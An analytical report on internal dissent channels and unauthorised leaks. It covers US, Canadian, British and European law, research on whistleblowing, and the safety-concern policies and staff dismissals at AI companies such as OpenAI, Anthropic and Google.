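The evidence on reprisal is contradictory. The Project On Government Oversight reported that every submitter who answered a 2016 survey described negative consequences. There may have been only one such respondent, since Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, obtained an unredacted page of the results and noted that every figure was either 0 or 100 per cent. The same study found only about five reports of reprisal across the agency in three years, though people who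 fear reprisal may be afraid to report it.

Surveys of all staff are more useful because they cover far more people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) reports that 77 per cent of its staff said in 2015 that it was safe to speak up, compared with 45 per cent in 1998. But about a third thought that using a formal dissent process would damage a career, and about half did not know whether it would.

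The process has not kept all objections inside the agency either. Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, wrote that in every year but one there, he heard from more of the regulator's staff than from workers at all the nuclear plants combined. Talking to an outside group is not necessarily a leak, and the people who contacted him were probably unhappier than their colleagues. Still, the commission's study warned that staff who fear raising concerns internally may take them to Congress, interest groups or the media.

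### Whether a reply is enough

In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) found wide agreement among his interviewees at the commission that it would keep its dissent programmes even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal hearing. He also wrote that managers needed to help submitters accept the outcome, or others would be discouraged from coming forward. Submitters seem to want more than a hearing. According to the Project On Government Oversight, most people who had used the programmes said in a 2018 survey that they cared more about effectiveness than efficiency.

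The quality of the reply probably matters a good deal. An engineer can read the panel's report, see where it disagrees and appeal, whereas a diplomat may receive only a restatement of the policy. Cassidy could not recall a formal answer to his message on Iraq. He learned long afterwards that officials had seen merit in it, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks". Lutz and Cole (2025), in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, drew on discussions with former leaders and staff of the regulator and recommended faster handling, with less effort spent on issues of little safety significance. That is sensible for minor disputes, but the independent review makes the process more credible than the State Department's, and cutting it back could weaken that credibility.

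Even an excellent reply would not resolve some objections. Annelle Sheline, who worked on human rights at the State Department, signed dissent messages about Gaza and then resigned publicly in March 2024. This is roughly the course the State Department describes to prospective staff, who are told they may dissent internally but must defend official policy in public or consider resigning. Daniel Hale thought the drone programme was wrong, and a panel's explanation of how it worked would probably not have changed his mind.

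The case of Terry Albury, the FBI agent, might have been different, because a confidential dissent process with an independent panel would have suited the paper he wrote but never submitted. The process might not have prevented his leak, but it could have eased his fears of being ignored or branded a traitor.

### Canada's conditional defence

Canada gives some people bound to secrecy a possible defence if they go public. The defence is in section 15 of the Security of Information Act, which Parliament renamed the Foreign Interference and Security of Information Act in 2024. It applies to people permanently bound to secrecy, including current and former staff of the main intelligence bodies, when prosecutors charge them with disclosing certain operational secrets. The accused must show four things:

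1. They acted to expose a crime that they reasonably believed someone had committed, was committing or was about to commit while working for the government.
2. Before disclosing anything, they took the concern and all the relevant information they had to the head of their organisation or, if that was not practical, to the deputy attorney general.
3. If they received no response within a reasonable time, they went to the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, an independent watchdog, and received no timely response there either.
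4. The public interest in disclosure outweighed the public interest in secrecy. A judge considers the seriousness of the crime, the harm done and whether the person revealed more than necessary.

The accused can skip the second and third conditions only if disclosure was necessary to prevent death or grievous bodily harm.

This defence is much narrower than the phrase "public-interest defence" suggests. It does not cover lawful policy. The third condition also requires that the watchdog has not replied, so if it replies promptly that nothing is wrong, the accused seems to lose the defence. Under such a rule, Snowden would have failed the second condition because he never took a complaint to the head of the NSA. The number of files he copied would have counted against him under the fourth.

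### Shayler and the British rule

David Shayler, a former officer of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave secret documents to a newspaper in 1997. Prosecutors charged him under the Official Secrets Act 1989, which forbids current and former intelligence staff to disclose anything about their work without authority. He argued that he had acted in the public interest and that the Act violated his right to free expression.

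The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected both arguments in *R v Shayler* in March 2002. Lord Bingham reasoned that the ban was not absolute. Shayler could have gone to a staff counsellor outside the service, or to the police, the attorney general or ministers. He could also have asked for permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. A jury later convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to six months in prison.

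The ruling therefore depended on internal channels being real alternatives. But the judges decided the point before the trial, without evidence on how those officials had treated earlier complaints. A minister might also be badly placed to decide on a request to publish something embarrassing to the government. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended both an independent commissioner to investigate such complaints and a public-interest defence. Parliament passed a new National Security Act in 2023 without adding either.

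### From Guja to Halet

The European Court of Human Rights treats going public as a last resort, but does not always require people to report internally first. In *Guja v Moldova* (2008), it considered the dismissal of Iacob Guja, a press officer for Moldova's prosecutor general. He had given a newspaper letters suggesting that a senior politician had put pressure on prosecutors. The court found that his dismissal violated his freedom of expression, and set out six questions for such cases:

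- Did the person have another effective way to report the matter?
- How strong was the public interest in the information?
- Was it authentic?
- How much harm did the disclosure do?
- Did the person act in good faith?
- How severe was the punishment?

The court applied these questions to an intelligence officer in *Bucur and Toma v Romania* (2013). Constantin Bucur noticed signs of illegal wiretapping of journalists and politicians. He told his superiors, who reprimanded him. He then told a member of the parliamentary committee overseeing the service, who advised him to hold a press conference. Romanian courts gave him a suspended prison sentence. The European court ruled in his favour, partly because he had no effective official channel.

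*Halet v Luxembourg* (2023) extended protection to some disclosures about lawful conduct. Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PwC, gave a journalist 16 documents on the legal tax practices of large companies. Luxembourg's courts convicted him and fined him €1,000. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found by 12 votes to 5 that the conviction violated his rights. It held that information can be of public interest if it shows lawful but reprehensible conduct or raises a serious matter for debate, although evidence of a crime carries more weight. It also accepted that complaining inside PwC about its normal, legal business would have been pointless.

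That reasoning fits Hale's or Manning's objections better than anything in Canadian or American law does, but it would not necessarily excuse their disclosures. Halet disclosed a few private tax documents. The court expects greater discretion from public servants and would weigh any harm to national security, so Manning's disclosure of hundreds of thousands of records would be very difficult to defend under the same reasoning.

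### The security services' objections

When the British government consulted on new secrecy laws in 2021, it argued against a public-interest defence because people who disclose secrets can rarely judge the harm, since they see only some of the relevant information. A court may later decide that they were wrong, but it cannot make the information secret again. Intelligence services also argue that prosecutors might have to reveal further secrets to prove that a disclosure was harmful, and so might drop the case. Informants may be less willing to talk if any officer can decide to publish what they said.

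These arguments are strong against a defence based only on good intentions, but weaker against Canada's version, which gives the government a chance to correct the problem, or explain the danger, before anyone goes public. Officials have good reason to answer a complaint when they know that the complainant may have a defence if everyone ignores it.

It is less clear whether such a defence leads to more disclosures. Canada has had its rule since 2001 without an obvious surge in leaks, and no acquittal under it seems to have been reported. But prosecutions are rare and the conditions are strict, so Canada's experience is weak evidence of what a more generous law would do. People might also publish in the mistaken belief that the law protects them.

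A conditional defence would at least give potential leakers a legal reason to report internally first. American law gives them very little reason to. Natalie Edwards, the Treasury official, says she complained internally before she leaked, but that was no defence to the charge.

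## What research shows about reporting channels and insider harm

The State Department created its Dissent Channel partly because it hoped diplomats who could object internally would leak less. Supporters of stronger whistleblower laws often make a similar argument about inspectors general. They claim that people with access to protected material who believe it shows something wrong are less likely to disclose it without permission if they have a more credible channel.

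As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether protected channels prevent leaks. A researcher would need to compare similar staff with and without such a channel, and would need a reliable count of who leaked and why. The gap in contractors' protection before 2018 nearly created two such groups, but too few people leaked to compare them. Researchers have instead studied who reports misconduct, where they report it, and what happens at organisations that receive many reports.

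### The study that comes closest

In 2010 the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' reprisal claims, surveyed federal staff about wrongdoing at work. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) uses the 42,020 responses to examine what distinguished people who reported wrongdoing from those who didn't. In the year before the survey, 3,770 respondents had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency or obtained direct evidence of it. Of these, 1,764 had told someone who might be able to act, such as a supervisor, and 1,312 had not reported it at all.

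Moral concerns were a better predictor than organisational factors of whether people reported wrongdoing. Those who cared most about the fair treatment of others were more likely to report, and those who cared most about loyalty to their organisation were less likely. But only organisational factors, such as whether the agency taught its staff how to disclose wrongdoing, predicted whether people reported internally or externally.

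This is encouraging for anyone designing a channel, because an agency can change its training much more easily than its employees' consciences. But it falls well short of showing that better channels prevent leaks. The board questioned people only once, after they had decided what to do, so someone whose report had gone badly might have described the agency more harshly. External reports were also not necessarily leaks, since they could have gone to Congress or the Government Accountability Office. Only 0.6 per cent of those who saw wrongdoing, roughly two dozen people, told the news media.

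The board also surveyed civil servants, whereas Manning was a soldier and Snowden worked for a contractor. The CIA did not take part. The wrongdoing respondents described most often was waste in a badly managed programme, not a policy they thought wrong.

### Whether anyone will act

The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board published its own analysis of the survey in *Blowing the Whistle* (2011). The board had asked all respondents what would matter to them in deciding whether to report a problem. Ninety per cent said it would be important that someone would correct the problem, while 62 per cent said the same about protection from reprisal. When asked about possible worries, 54 per cent said that a belief that nothing would be done would affect their decision to at least some extent, compared with 37 per cent for fear of suspension, demotion or dismissal. The most common worry, at 74 per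 cent, was whether they had enough proof.

These answers suggest that a ban on reprisal deals with a justified worry, but not the main one. Of the people identified as the source of a report, about 36 per cent said managers had punished or threatened them for it, almost the same share as in 1992. Intelligence staff, who can also lose their clearances, probably have more reason to fear reprisal than most civil servants.

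People may also be poor judges of what they would do. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people, and found that different factors were linked to intending to report and actually reporting. Dungan and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 9.4 per cent of participants blew the whistle when they had the chance. *Intention without action* (Oelrich, 2021) objected that scholars had long warned that intentions may not predict behaviour without gathering much evidence for it. The size of the gap is therefore unclear, and it would be especially hard to measure for leaks because no experimenter can realistically ask people to choose whether to commit a serious crime.

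Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, studied tips to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). After OSHA issued a press release, tips about nearby sites in the same industry rose by about 15 per cent. The rise was larger when the press release featured misconduct that whistleblowers had reported, and in counties that protected employees better. The additional tips led to more inspections and fewer injuries.

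This is probably the best evidence that people report more when they can see the recipient act, and that protection adds to the effect. It applies only partly to secret work. A safety regulator can name an employer and describe what its inspectors found, but an inspector general at an intelligence agency can seldom say much in public about a successful complaint. Heese and Leonelli also counted new tips, many of which may have come from people who would otherwise have said nothing, and did not measure whether anyone went to the regulator instead of a newspaper.

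Larger studies have the same gap. *Does Whistleblowing Protection Save Lives?* uses 18,303 annual observations of companies in 60 countries between 2003 and 2023, but it measures workplace safety as its outcome, not unauthorised disclosure.

### How many go inside first

Lewis, Trygstad and Vandekerckhove (2026), in *Whistleblowing and Freedom of Expression in Working Life*, reviewed earlier research and concluded that people who report externally have often tried to report internally first. They also cite findings that only about half of those who see wrongdoing report it. The federal survey fits this pattern. A third of those who saw wrongdoing told their immediate supervisor, 5.1 per cent told an inspector general and 1.8 per cent told a member of Congress or congressional staff. Respondents could give more than one answer, and the board did not publish the order in which they approached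 people.

Similarly, a journalist who worked on The Guardian's Snowden coverage wrote in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that almost all the whistleblowers he had worked with had tried and failed to use an official channel before approaching the media or legislators. But his experience, like the court records of leak cases, leaves out most people whose complaints succeeded.

Even a perfect count of people who reported internally before leaking would fit two opposite explanations. They might not have leaked if someone had taken them seriously, or complaining might have been a step towards leaking. Some of the best-known leakers also differ from the typical whistleblower in this research. Reality Winner, for example, had been in her job for less than three months. Lewis and colleagues cite a review of nearly three decades of studies, which found that whistleblowers tend to be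 older, long-serving employees who know the internal channels.

### Busy hotlines and fewer lawsuits

The records companies keep of internal reports are much better than those governments publish. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses data on nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 US companies, obtained from a firm that runs their hotlines. Companies that received more reports went on to have fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts involved were smaller.

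Their summary of an earlier draft, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), reports that a company with hotline use one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much use typically varies between companies) had 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9 per cent less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9 and 20.4 per cent.

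This is probably because managers learn about problems early enough to fix them. But well-run companies may both encourage reports and get into less legal trouble, and the study can't fully separate the effect of reporting from that of good management. In the earlier draft, companies with weaker corporate governance were less likely to use their reporting systems actively.

Stubben and Welch's finding about reports to regulators is more relevant to leaks. They found no association between how busy a company's hotline was and how many external reports it had. There should have been fewer if busy hotlines kept people from going outside, and more if they mainly stirred up complaints. Regulators are lawful recipients, and people may go to them for different reasons than they would go to a newspaper. Still, this is the closest the company data come to testing whether internal channels prevent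 leaks, and the result doesn't support the claim that they do.

The subjects of the reports also limit the comparison. About 55 per cent concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and another 12 per cent concerned misuse of company property. A manager can discipline a thief or a bully without changing what the company does, but someone who conscientiously objects to the company's main product wants a much bigger change.

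### Support at work and insider threats

Security researchers have also asked why insiders turn against an employer. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016) accepted that monitoring and punishment are necessary, but warned that using them excessively can alienate staff and make the threat worse. They focused on perceived organisational support, or how far employees believe their organisation values their work, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly.

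Researchers first rated three incidents in which disgruntled insiders had deliberately caused harm. Perceived support was low in all three, job engagement was low in two, and relations with co-workers were poor in only one. The researchers then surveyed people who knew about insider cases at their own organisations and received 23 usable responses, each from a different organisation. Respondents estimated how supported their colleagues felt and how often colleagues used computers to commit theft or sabotage.

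Each additional point of perceived support on a five-point scale was associated with a drop of 1.04 points in misbehaviour (95 per cent confidence interval 0.41 to 2.71). Fairness at work, measured separately, had a weaker link to misbehaviour, with a drop of 0.35 points (interval 0.12 to 0.78).

Moore and colleagues recruited a tiny sample through a professional network, and only 22 per cent of respondents answered every question. They acknowledged that the results could not represent organisations in general. Each respondent estimated both support and misbehaviour, so someone with a low opinion of their employer might have rated both badly.

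Moore and colleagues also built a computer model of an organisation with about 1,000 employees. It produced about six insider incidents over 20 years, and about half as many when employees became dissatisfied less often and recovered more often. But they had assumed that a fixed 0.2 per cent of disgruntled employees would attack each year, so fewer disgruntled employees had to mean fewer incidents. The model therefore illustrates their theory but does not test it.

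This work offers little evidence about leaks motivated by conscience. It mainly concerns malicious acts, and a later article on the same approach, *Reducing insider risk through positive deterrence*, also describes its purpose as reducing disgruntlement. An employee can feel well treated and still be horrified by what the organisation does to other people. The work's strongest connection to reporting channels is its measure of fairness, which includes whether employees have a say in decisions and can appeal them. A credible channel offers both, though Moore and colleagues did not examine reporting channels separately.

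### A worked choice

The federal survey suggests that people care more about whether a report will achieve something than about whether it is safe. An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose an analyst values correcting a wrong at 100 points and can leak, report internally or say nothing. Each option's score is the chance of correction multiplied by 100, minus the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity in points.

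| Option | Chance of correction | Chance of punishment | Cost of punishment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 40% | 50% | 60 | 40 − 30 = 10 |
| Report through a poor channel | 5% | 50% | 30 | 5 − 15 = −10 |
| Report through the same channel, without reprisal | 5% | 0% | 30 | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Report through a better channel | 20% | 10% | 30 | 20 − 3 = 17 |
| Say nothing | 0% | 0% | None | 0 |

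With the poor channel, reporting is worse than silence and leaking is the best option. Ending reprisal makes reporting better than silence, but leaking still scores 10 points to reporting's 5. Even with no risk of reprisal, reporting becomes the best option only if the channel's chance of correcting the problem rises above 10 per cent.

If harsher enforcement raised the chance of punishment for leaking from 50 to 70 per cent, leaking would score minus 2. The analyst with only the poor channel would then say nothing, so the agency would avoid the leak but not learn about the problem.

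The table lists the options as alternatives, but someone can report internally and leak later. The better channel fails 80 per cent of the time, and if leaking still scores 10 after a failed report, the analyst has the same reason to leak as before. Under these assumptions, a channel good enough to make everyone report first would prevent only one leak in five. It would prevent more if a careful answer persuaded some people that they were wrong or had at least had a fair hearing.

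A failed report can also identify a later leaker, because investigators often begin with people known to have objected. If the analyst has the poor channel without reprisal, and a failed report does not make a later leak more dangerous, reporting first and leaking if that fails scores 14.5, which is better than leaking at once. But if the failed report raises the chance of punishment for a later leak from 50 to just 58 per cent, the score falls slightly below 10, and the analyst would do better to leak immediately. A law against dismissal would not remove this risk, but a channel that reliably concealed the analyst's identity might.

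The model also leaves out the harm that a leak could do to other people, which a conscientious person would presumably weigh. It assumes that the analyst has correctly identified wrongdoing and can estimate the chances of success, though a new employee may have no idea how often complaints succeed. Many people also don't decide this way. Someone may feel bound by an oath not to leak, whatever the model's score, or feel obliged to speak out even when it is almost certain to fail.

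### Why counting leaks won't settle it

Leaks of conscience are rare, which makes it difficult to judge an improved channel by whether leaks decline. Suppose they occur independently at a known average rate of ten per decade, and a reform halves the true rate to five. The number in any one decade would still vary by chance, following a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events.

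A researcher who accepts at most a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm can conclude that leaks have fallen only if the decade brings four or fewer. At the old rate, four or fewer leaks would occur 2.9 per cent of the time, while five or fewer would occur 6.7 per cent of the time, which is above the limit. If a reform halved the rate, the decade would bring four or fewer leaks only about 44 per cent of the time, so the researcher would miss even a reform this successful more often than not.

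If the reform reduced leaks by a quarter, the chance of detecting it would be only 13 per cent. If it halved leaks, waiting 20 years would raise the chance of detection to 79 per cent, but by then the government would probably also have changed its secrecy laws and computer systems.

Nobody knows the true baseline rate of leaks, because some leakers are never caught. Leaks may not be independent either, since a famous one can encourage imitators or lead agencies to tighten security. A simple count also treats a single leaked report and hundreds of thousands of leaked files as equal, though an agency would much rather prevent the larger leak.

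Counts of internal reports are hard to interpret. PEER, an advocacy group for public employees, cites official figures showing that federal staff made 906 formal disclosures of wrongdoing to the Office of Special Counsel in 2012 and 1,757 in 2024. Staff may have trusted the office more, been more aware of it or seen more wrongdoing. Complaints about prohibited treatment of staff, chiefly retaliation for whistleblowing, also rose from 2,304 in 2021 to 4,017 in 2024.

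Surveys of trust may offer another test, because trust seems to have changed a lot. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* (2023) puts the share of federal staff who had seen or experienced retaliation for whistleblowing at 8.1 per cent in 2010, 14.3 per cent in 2016 and 6.5 per cent in 2021. According to the board's *Notice Regarding* publications based on the original figures, it later revised its 2021 data but did not update the report.

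In March 2026 the Partnership for Public Service reported that only 22.5 per cent of federal employees felt confident that they could report a suspected violation without retribution, compared with 71.9 per cent in the government's own 2024 survey, according to *Federal workforce unhappy, disengaged, new survey finds* (2026). The two surveys are not strictly comparable. The government cancelled its 2025 survey, and the Partnership collected answers through a public link, according to Forrester's *Will The New Federal Government Employee Survey Meet Agency Needs?* Unhappy employees may therefore have been more likely to respond, which could account for some of the fall, but probably not for most of it.

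If less credible channels cause leaks, leaks should have become more common since 2024, but an increase would be hard to attribute to the channels. Washington Technology's *Survey of 11,000 feds underscores ‘layer cake of trauma’* (2026) describes widespread job losses and a steep fall in morale over the same period. People might leak because they had lost faith in inspectors general, or because they were angry about the cuts or opposed the administration's policies. The same events could have caused both the distrust and the leaks.

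A more practical study would follow the people who use a channel. If an agency introduced an independent review in some offices before others, researchers could compare how many staff with serious objections used it, whether they understood the answer and whether they would use it again. Researchers could also ask staff in confidential interviews whether they had considered taking their objections outside the agency. This would produce far more data than waiting for more prosecutions, though it would not measure leaks directly.

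### The case against expecting much

Good channels may encourage reporting without preventing many leaks motivated by conscience, partly because some leakers, like Manning with the war logs, want a public debate. Lewis and colleagues cite a distinction between two purposes of whistleblowing, protecting a person's freedom of expression and detecting breaches of law or dangers to health and safety. A confidential channel mainly serves the second purpose.

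In the worked example, someone who wanted a public debate would give no value to a correction made in secret, so even a channel with no reprisal and a high success rate would score 0 for them. The government could address their objection by declassifying more, but that would change secrecy policy, not the reporting channel.

Sceptics also argue that a channel may reveal a grievance without resolving it. To report a concern, an employee who is vaguely uneasy has to put the objection in writing and gather evidence. If managers reject it, the employee may become angrier and better informed, and can say that they tried the proper route. The Merit Systems Protection Board warned that employees who feel ignored may not come forward again, but it did not investigate how many take their concerns elsewhere.

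Stubben and Welch found that companies with busy hotlines had fewer lawsuits, which counts against the broader claim that internal reporting usually makes grievances worse. An organisation also can't respond to a grievance it has never heard, and an employee who becomes angrier after reporting one might have become just as angry without reporting it.

The argument is stronger for objections to lawful policy. A company can settle most complaints about harassment or theft without giving up anything it wants to keep, but an intelligence agency will usually refuse to end a programme it considers legal and valuable. If the agency invites objections to such programmes and rejects nearly all of them, some people may accept the decision and others may become more determined to leak. Nobody has measured how large either group is.

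## How AI companies have handled staff who object

Staff at AI companies mostly object to things their employers may lawfully do, such as releasing a model they consider unsafe. Government channels have handled such objections badly. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a policy on raising safety concerns. But Google and OpenAI have dismissed people who raised concerns or worked on safety, accusing them of mishandling confidential information.

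### Lemoine and Aschenbrenner

Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, was sentient. In April 2022 he sent executives a document setting out his evidence, much of it from his own conversations with the model. Google's reviewers, who included ethicists, told him the evidence did not support his claim. He then talked to people outside the company, and in June Google put him on paid leave for breaching confidentiality. Days later he published edited transcripts of the conversations. Google dismissed him in July, calling his claims "wholly unfounded".

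Few specialists agreed with Lemoine about LaMDA. Google heard, examined and answered his claim, which is most of what a company can do through an internal channel when it rejects a claim, but he published anyway. The case fits the sceptics' argument that a failed report can strengthen a grievance, though Lemoine was so sure of his conclusion that he might have published sooner if nobody at Google had listened.

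The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 is harder to judge because he and OpenAI explain it differently. He worked on the company's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, especially Chinese ones, from stealing its research secrets and model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, can run it. By his account, as described in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he shared the memo with the board after a major security incident, and human resources gave him an official warning for it. He says the company later told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again.

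OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking information. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, the company dismissed his colleague Pavel Izmailov on the same ground. Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a safety brainstorming document that he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier, after checking it for sensitive details. OpenAI told *The New York Times* in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his dismissal, and it disputed his description of its security.

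Both accounts could be partly right. OpenAI may have had a valid reason to discipline Aschenbrenner and chosen the harshest penalty because of the memo. Office politics may also have mattered, since The Decoder described him as an ally of the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Aschenbrenner says that before his dismissal the company questioned him about his loyalty and what he did during that episode. If his account is accurate, OpenAI punished him for informing its board, which oversees the company much as an intelligence committee oversees an agency.

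### The exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Resigning also carried risks at the time. The Information reports that OpenAI had a little-known policy requiring departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to criticise the company, to keep equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024, refused to sign and expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After the terms became public in May, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity and released most former staff from the agreements. Whistleblowers also complained about the company's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator Frances Haugen had gone to about Facebook.

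Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish.

In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former AI company staff, most of them from OpenAI, signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They wanted companies to give up agreements that stopped staff from criticising their company over risks. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.

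In return, the signatories accepted that once an adequate process of this kind existed, staff should use it before going public. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to tell the public about risks. This is unusually direct evidence of what would persuade insiders to report internally first, though they might not act as they say.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Reports to the hotline, which opened in April, went to OpenAI's own staff, but the signatories had asked for a channel that also reached outsiders.

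### What the two published policies promise

OpenAI first published its three-page policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, is a much longer revision. In December 2025, Anthropic published a narrower policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework. Anthropic's current commitments are in the framework itself, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July.

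| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, agents and anyone else providing services to the company | Staff |
| What about | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that the company's AI could cause harm | Possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| To whom | For safety concerns, colleagues and managers first, then the Compliance team or an anonymous line that it runs | A choice of recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to that officer |
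| Protection promised | No retaliation, including for good-faith reports to outside authorities | No retaliation, and no non-disparagement terms that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public |
| Contractors | Covered, but asked to tell their own employer first about some matters | Unclear |
| Disagreement with a lawful release | Staff may raise it, but Compliance may conclude that the right people made the decision | Covered only if the release breaches the policy |

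Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists two other routes for safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its products and a general forum where staff can suggest improvements. Staff can use the forum to object to a release, but the company's commitments to investigate and inform the board apply to reports of noncompliance.

OpenAI's definition of a safety concern is much broader. Its examples include insufficient safeguards against known misuse and gaps in the process for launching a model. OpenAI considers staff to be acting in good faith if they reasonably believe a concern "needs to be further addressed", so the promise of protection seems to cover someone who thinks a lawful release is a mistake. OpenAI also tells staff that disagreement with a decision does not by itself mean something has gone wrong, if colleagues made the decision with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful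 debate.

Suppose a researcher believes that a new model is too dangerous to release, although the company has run every test its framework requires. At OpenAI, the researcher would normally argue against the release in launch discussions. If that failed, they could take the concern to Compliance, anonymously if they wished. Compliance would consult specialists and ask whether the right people were making the decision with enough information. It could then let the decision stand, or refer it to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this process is not a formal investigation.

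The same researcher would have no breach to report at Anthropic, where the range of possible breaches has probably narrowed. The company's earlier framework committed it to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what its competitors did. Since February 2026 it has described the strongest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It still promises to delay development or release if necessary in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead in highly capable AI. Outside those circumstances, an employee who thinks Anthropic should wait for stronger safeguards is disagreeing with the policy, much like an analyst who objects to a court-approved surveillance programme.

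The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's dissent process would give this researcher an independent panel, an explanation of the decision and a chance to appeal. Neither company's published policy offers any of these.

### How they score

OpenAI passes the first test, covering the person, because someone in Snowden's position, working there through another company, could use the same anonymous line as an employee. Anthropic partly passes. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, found in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) that the December policy seemed to include research partners and outside evaluators, but that its exact coverage of them and of contractors was unclear. The July framework refers only to "Anthropic staff".

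OpenAI partly covers objections to lawful decisions, because it accepts such concerns but may examine only how the decisions were made. Anthropic's noncompliance channel does not cover someone who objects to a release that follows the rules, though it would work well for someone who discovered that a colleague had skipped a required safety review. Anthropic's employees also have a practical advantage over people who do secret government work, because the company shares its full, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 of them, who can compare these with the public versions.

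Neither channel is very independent. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or release models and also receives reports of noncompliance. Alternative recipients reduce this conflict of interest, since at least one must be a board member when a report concerns the officer. The board also receives quarterly updates on reports, whether or not the company substantiates them. OpenAI staff have no stated right to take a safety concern directly to the board committee. The company can refer a concern to the Safety Advisory Group, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) recommended ending OpenAI leaders' power to override that group.

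Both companies promise not to retaliate, but neither policy names anyone outside the company who could reinstate a dismissed employee. Courts and outside authorities may help in some cases, depending on the law and what the employee reported. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) notes that a company's promise may not be enforceable, because American employment contracts typically let the employer dismiss staff at its discretion. It advises anyone with a serious concern to see a lawyer before reporting it internally.

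That advice rests partly on figures that look more alarming than they are. AIWI says that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported internally. But it also says that 75 per cent of successful whistleblowers to the commission in 2021 had reported internally first, so most retaliation cases would involve such people even if internal reporting carried no extra risk. The two figures describe different groups, so comparing them cannot reliably measure the extra risk. Internal reporting probably does carry some, because an employer is unlikely to punish someone for a confidential report it does not know about.

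The last test is whether the person who made a report learns the outcome, and OpenAI partly passes. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, it promises only to tell the person when the review has ended, with no deadline, and Compliance shares outcomes "to the extent appropriate". Anthropic's framework requires the company to document its findings and inform the board about reports, but its section on noncompliance contains no promise to tell the person who made the report, so it fails on its published wording.

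AIWI judged that OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, and called the revised policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company. But it found no appeals process and no published measures of whether the system works. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, scored eight companies on their whistleblowing policies and gave none of them any points for appeals or for measuring effectiveness. Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with its December policy through internal and external reviews, which AIWI considered a first among leading AI companies. If Anthropic published the results, staff could see how well the channel has worked.

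### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published whistleblowing policies when AIWI checked in January 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google's general code of conduct, which covers contractors as well as employees, lists places to report concerns and promises no retaliation. Meta's reporting line is public, but its code refers to a whistleblower policy that outsiders cannot read. xAI has stated that its employees have protections that let them report "imminent threats to public safety" to government agencies. Those protections would leave out most concerns about a model's longer-term risks.

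Google and xAI gave the institute more details in a survey, so a company may have internal rules even if it hasn't published them. But someone deciding whether to join one of the three companies, or whether its channel is safe, can't check those rules in advance.

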